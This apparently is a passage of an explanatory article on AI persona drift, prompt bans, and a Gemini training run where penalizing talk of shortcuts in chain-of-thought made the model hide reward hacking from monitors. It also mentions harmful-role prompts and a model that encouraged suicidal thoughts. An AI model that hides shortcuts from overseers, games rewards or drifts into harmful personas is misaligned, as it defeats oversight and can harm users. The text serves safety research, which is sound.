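Real tasks are unlikely to follow such a neat rule. Sinha and colleagues examined AI agents' failures on more realistic tasks and judged that 20–48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These judgements were subjective and covered only failures, so they don't show how often one error leads to another. The difficulty of each step may matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could maintain a written counter that went up by one each turn, in conditions where Sinha's running total broke down.

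### Drifting away from the assistant

A long conversation can also change a model's manner without any clear first error. Developers train language models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the models can also imitate many other characters from their training text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) measured how far models move away from the assistant character during a conversation.

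The researchers told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a trickster. Each model answered 240 questions under several versions of each role, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over the answers that fitted the role. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A high score along it means the model's activity resembles its activity when it answers as its normal assistant self.

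A stronger AI model played the user in 100 conversations of each of four kinds, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested model's scores stayed in the normal range in conversations about coding or writing, but fell much further in those that resembled therapy or turned to philosophical questions about AI. The messages that lowered the score included emotional disclosures, demands that the tested model describe its experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

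In a separate test, the researchers gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Lower first-turn scores correlated moderately (0.39–0.52) with more harmful answers. A low score did not always mean bad behaviour, though. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In these conversations, a model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, so drift did not simply build on itself. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's score, but only 10% of the variation in how far the score had moved since the previous answer. Drift could still build on itself through the user, who may respond to a strange answer with a stranger message.

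Ordinary requests could also move a model back toward normal behavior, whereas they do not usually ease a former smoker's craving. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock tips. After enough practical questions, its score returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

The researchers then set a minimum score, a method they call activation capping. If the score falls below the minimum while the model is answering, the software raises it to the minimum. For example, if the minimum were 10, a score of 6 would become 10 and a score of 12 would not change. The actual minimum was close to the typical score for normal answers.

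Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering the models' scores on four tests of general ability. But the test used 1,100 prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, not conversations that drifted. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave more than a quarter of the answers harmful.

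The evidence that capping helps with gradual drift comes from a handful of replayed conversations. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The tests did not include the strongest models of the time, or any model that reasoned before answering.

### What does not carry over

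The pharmacological explanations of priming don't apply to a model, because a wrong answer in its context does not suppress craving and then let it rebound. Goode and Maren also note that an animal may learn something new when it encounters the drug again, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

Shame has no established role in models either. If a model reacted to its own failures as Marlatt thought people do, a mistake presented as its own should do more damage than the same mistake from a user. Nam's results are mixed. On controversial questions, the model reversed its stance in 28% of answers when the opposite opinion was presented as its own earlier view, and in 18% when that opinion came from the user. In coding, however, wrong suggestions from a user reduced accuracy by 45%, while mistakes presented as the model's own reduced it by 36%. Models also tend to agree with users, which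 makes this a poor test of shame, but the results do not require shame as an explanation.

Models still show a looser resemblance to the violation effect. A person who lapses may conclude that they are still an addict and act like one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a history of errors may shift a model toward a personality that makes errors. In both accounts, past behaviour changes later behaviour, but the model only has to predict from text, which someone else may have written.

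The effects also last for different lengths of time. Two cigarettes affected the smokers in Shadel's study over the following two weeks, whereas a model's bad answer stops affecting it when a new session starts, unless saved notes or a summary carry the answer forward.

None of these experiments tested reversion, but the GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues retrained could be used to test it. Researchers could insert one of its old misaligned answers into an ordinary conversation, then ask about something unrelated. They would do the same with a GPT-4o that had received only the good training. A larger rise in misaligned answers in the retrained model would be the closest counterpart to drug-primed reinstatement. The inserted answer should contain no code or Python formatting, because both are already known triggers.

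### Restart, then check

After a model slips, the easiest response is to start a new session or delete the bad turn. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy on their task, because the latest total contained everything the model needed. An agent halfway through a legal case cannot discard its history so easily, but a developer can remove or correct the bad answer and keep the rest.

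Asking the model to check its earlier work is less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled up the context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

Training can help too. Nam and colleagues trained small models on questions with wrong answers in the context. When test conversations contained earlier mistakes, these models scored 43% higher on average than models given the same kind of training without the wrong answers. The training made them better at ignoring inserted mistakes, but not necessarily at correcting their own over several attempts.

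The developer should save a copy of the conversation before deleting a bad turn, because deleting it does not explain why it appeared. They can then resend the request that led to the slip with the full history, with the bad turn removed, and in a new session without any saved notes, repeating each test many times.

If the behaviour appears only with the full history, the bad turn was probably sustaining it. If it continues after that turn is removed but stops in a new session, something else in the conversation is causing it, perhaps a summary that repeats the bad answer. If it also appears in a new session, the cause is in the request, the standing instructions or the weights, and restarting will not fix it. Even when restarting works, the developer has to find the cause of the first slip, because the same conditions could produce another in a different session.

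## What happens when a thought or behaviour is forbidden

Restarting a session helps only after a model has slipped. To prevent the slip, a developer might forbid the behaviour with an instruction in the context or a penalty during training. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that bans work, because trying not to think about something can make the thought return more often.

### The white bear

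In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. The students rang a bell each time they thought of the bear, which happened more than once a minute. When the researchers then asked them to think of the bear on purpose, they thought of it more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

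Wegner later explained this with ironic process theory. When people suppress a thought, one mental process searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. A second process checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, but it can only recognize a white bear by keeping the idea of one active. While the search works, the person mostly thinks about other things. When the person is tired or busy, the search weakens, but the checking continues because it takes little effort, and the thought of the bear returns.

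The theory predicts two effects, both measured against people who think about the same thing on purpose. Immediate enhancement is an increase in the thought while a person is still trying to suppress it, and rebound is an increase after they stop trying.

Earlier meta-analyses had consistently found rebound but very little immediate enhancement. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) examined 31 studies to see whether either effect depended on mental load, such as remembering a long number while suppressing a thought. Rebound occurred with or without load, but immediate enhancement occurred only under load, as Wegner had predicted.

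*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, an older meta-analysis, found a small to moderate rebound that varied with the thought and with how researchers counted its occurrences. People with clinical diagnoses did not show a larger rebound than others, though few of the studies included them.

Some kinds of suppression do not seem to backfire. PsyPost's *Rethinking thought suppression* describes a study in which people practised blocking thoughts of particular events. Afterwards they remembered less about those events, the thoughts were less vivid and upsetting, and the researchers found no rebound. One possible reason is that people in this kind of training see a reminder and block the memory at that point, whereas Wegner's students had to watch for a thought that could come at any moment.

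### Smokers who tried not to think about smoking

The white bear effect could also matter to someone who is trying not to think about a drug. *I suppress therefore I smoke* (Erskine, Georgiou and Kvavilashvili, 2010) tested this with smokers who recorded their cigarettes every day for three weeks. In the second week, one group also tried not to think about smoking, another deliberately thought about it, and a control group only kept the record. There were 85 smokers, none of whom was trying to quit, according to Pacific Standard's *How Not to Stop Smoking*.

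The Association for Psychological Science's *Smokers Trying to Give Up* reports that in the second week, people who suppressed their thoughts smoked almost four fewer cigarettes each than the control group. In the third week, after they had stopped suppressing, they smoked nearly three more than either of the other groups.

Suppression therefore reduced smoking for as long as it lasted. Over the two weeks combined, people in the suppression group each smoked about one cigarette fewer than those in the control group, because the rebound was smaller than the earlier reduction. The study ended too soon to show whether the extra smoking continued. Erskine worries that smokers who see the reduction in the second week could come to rely on a method that fails them later.

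People who generally tried to suppress their thoughts had also tried to quit more often. Suppression may cause attempts to quit to fail, but repeated attempts could also teach people to suppress. Some other studies have found no link between suppressing thoughts and smoking more, so the evidence for a rebound in drug use is weaker than for a rebound in thoughts.

### Bans in a prompt

A ban in a model's instructions usually names what it forbids, so the forbidden word becomes part of the context. After some kinds of training, such wording can act as a trigger, as the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did. Two recent studies tested for ironic effects in models without such training and got conflicting results.

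Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that language models do show ironic rebound. They gave nine open models prompts that named a topic, banned one word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, banned "sheep" and then described cows and pigs. The researchers then measured how likely the banned word was to come next, without having the models write anything.

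The rebound is measured in bits, with each bit doubling the banned word's probability. If that probability was 1 in 1,024 after the longest distracting text and 1 in 128 after a shorter one, the rebound would be 3 bits. When the distracting text was on the same topic, the rebound averaged about 2.8 bits across all lengths in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making the banned word roughly seven times as likely. In GPT-OSS-20B it averaged only 0.1 bits.

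The baseline makes these figures hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues compared each prompt with the same ban followed by the longest text, not with a prompt that named the word without banning it. Models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their input, so "sheep" would probably be more likely soon after any sentence that contained it. Text about cows and pigs would also make "sheep" more likely, even without a ban. At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions.

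The paper also describes the rebound as growing with longer distractions, but its detailed results show the rebound fading. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and type of text, the rebound had fallen to half its peak before the text reached the 25th percentile of length.

Mann and colleagues then switched off Llama's attention heads one at a time. Llama has over 1,000 of these components, and they determine which earlier words the model draws on. About 27% of them made the banned word more likely and 30% made it less likely. Most of the rebound came from 15–20 heads. Heads that only copy recent words could produce this result without anything like Wegner's monitor.

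*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) made the missing comparison between banning a concept and openly mentioning it. The study combined requests, such as one to describe an arctic environment, with different instructions about a concept, such as white bears. It covered 17 concepts and mainly used the model Llama-3.1-8B.

They used a probe to find out whether the concept was active inside the model. This is the kind of simple classifier that Rupa and Andy used to look for memorized text. The model's activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which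 converts to a score of 0.82.

Ramnauth and Scassellati set the probes' weights using sentences with and without each concept. The probes then classified about 80% of new examples correctly. The table shows averages over all the concepts, with white bears as the example. The probe scores come from the model's last layer, at the words associated with the concept.

| Instruction added to the request | Probe score | Similarity of the answer to the concept |
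|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.275 |
| Include white bears | 0.87 | 0.395 |
| Do not mention white bears | 0.85 | 0.284 |
| Do not mention flowers | – | 0.299 |

The probe detected a banned concept almost as easily as a required one, which is unsurprising because both prompts name the concept. When the ban only described the concept, for example as a large white arctic mammal, the average score across layers was 0.55, compared with 0.77 for an open mention and 0.14 for no mention. Two other models showed the same pattern.

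Ramnauth and Scassellati also suggest that banned concepts leak into answers. Their evidence is that answers written under a ban were slightly closer to the banned concept than answers written without any instruction. But the answers were closer still when the prompt banned something unrelated, so banning the concept itself cannot explain the difference.

The ban may also have been less effective than it looks. None of the answers analyzed under the ban contained the banned word, but the researchers had excluded answers that did. The comparison is missing 33 of the 408 answers. If all 33 were excluded for containing the word, the ban failed 8% of the time, not much less than the 10% of answers that used the word when the prompt didn't mention it.

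The evidence still supports the claim that naming something in a ban makes it active inside the model. Neither study shows that a ban makes the forbidden thing more likely than an open mention does, which is what an ironic effect means in people. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the strong version of the effect did not appear consistently.

A ban can still increase the influence of what it forbids, but more subtly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions and finished answers and had it write reasoning leading from one to the other. In one version, they told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They then measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word of the reasoning.

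This influence was 47.5 on the researchers' scale without the ban and 52.5 with it, although the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer. Peng and colleagues think the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, as Wegner's monitor does. This result is better evidence for a monitor than the other two studies provide, because the answer was in the context both with and without the ban. But the model did not reveal more of the answer, so the result is not evidence that bans cause the forbidden behaviour.

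None of these studies tested for rebound after the ban ended. In a model with fixed weights, deleting the ban from the context also removes its effect. If a later message lifts the ban but the earlier text stays, the forbidden word can still influence the model. Researchers could compare such a conversation with one that names the word equally often but never bans it. If the model used the word more often after the ban than in the conversation without one, that would be a counterpart to the rebound in Wegner's students.

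### Penalties on written reasoning

A penalty in training changes the model's weights, and the forbidden thought or behaviour does not have to be named in the context. The penalty discourages whatever the grader detects, which may not be what the developer wants to prevent.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

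*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words about shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

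In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because a model can learn to take shortcuts whenever training rewards them.

Penalizing the model's talk about shortcuts made that talk rarer, as penalties normally do in training, whereas ironic rebound would have made it more common. The shortcuts themselves continued because they were still rewarded.

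Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and an honest attempt earns 6 on average. If the grader deducts 5 points for mentioning a shortcut, a mentioned shortcut earns 5 and an unmentioned one still earns 10, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the grader instead deducts 5 points for the shortcut itself, every shortcut earns 5, mentioned or not, and the honest attempt is the best choice. This second penalty only works if the grader can detect shortcuts without relying on the model's own account.

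People respond to such incentives too. A patient on parole who could go to prison for admitting a lapse may keep using and hide it. Robins's team could check what the Vietnam veterans said against urine samples. The equivalent check for a model is to inspect its solutions.

Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a second model could detect reward hacking far better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. A penalty that makes the reasoning less candid could therefore deprive the developer of one of the best ways to notice a reversion.

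The risk may differ between models, because some can control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model. If retraining has penalized such a model for mentioning the old behaviour, reasoning that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

### Teaching something else to do instead

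A ban doesn't specify what to do instead. In a second experiment, Wegner's team told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind. These students later showed a smaller rebound than students who were given no replacement thought.

Therapists use the same idea to treat self-injury and aggression. They stop rewarding the old behaviour and reward a replacement, such as asking for attention instead of hitting. The weakness of this approach is resurgence, as when students in the plane game clicked the old key more after the second one stopped working.

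Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe an experiment by Ritchey and others in which adults pressed on-screen buttons for points worth money. They pressed the first button more than 100 times a minute. When only a second button earned points, they stopped pressing the first and pressed the second more than 100 times a minute. When the second button also stopped earning points, they began pressing the first again, about 40 times a minute, although it still earned nothing.

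Resurgence can occur even when the replacement's reward only becomes smaller or less frequent. In treatment, this can happen by mistake or because therapists deliberately reduce the rewards over time. A change of setting can make resurgence worse. In another of Ritchey's experiments, people who lost the replacement's reward and also returned to the original setting pressed the old button more than the sum of the two separate effects would predict. A patient who goes home and soon loses a new job may likewise face more risk than either event alone would create.

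Most retraining of models already teaches a replacement behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 chat examples to show GPT-4o how to answer well, rather than just penalizing bad answers. Developers can do something similar in a prompt by asking for a text about cows and pigs instead of banning sheep. Mann and colleagues suggested such positive instructions but did not test them.

Peng and colleagues compared their ban with a replacement. They had the model outline abstract steps, such as making an inference and checking it, and then base its reasoning on the outline. The influence of the answer was 33.3, compared with 52.5 under the ban. The reasoning was also more useful for training. On a test of long conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 39.4 after training on the outlined reasoning, compared with 38.2 for ordinary reasoning and 35.5 for reasoning written under the ban. The outline may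 have helped by adding structure, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of replacing a ban.

Resurgence requires a learner that can detect when the replacement behaviour is no longer rewarded. An agent with fixed weights could detect this only from evidence in its context that its approach keeps failing. The Qwen model cheated on impossible coding tasks after a series of honest attempts failed, but it had never been retrained not to cheat.

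Further training could produce a closer counterpart. Suppose a retrained model gives the replacement answer 90% of the time, the old bad answer 1% and other answers 9%. A developer who thinks the replacement is too cautious might penalize it until it falls to 45%. If the remaining answers stay in the same proportion to each other, the old one rises to 5.5%, although nobody has rewarded it. The other answers rise by the same factor, so this increase alone would not show that the model's history matters.

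To test for resurgence, researchers would need a control model that learned the replacement but never had the bad training. They would penalize the replacement in both the control and the retrained model, without rewarding the bad behaviour in either. If the bad behaviour increased more in the retrained model, that would correspond to returning to the first button. A developer who plans to penalize something that retraining taught a model should run this comparison first and test for the old behaviour again afterwards.
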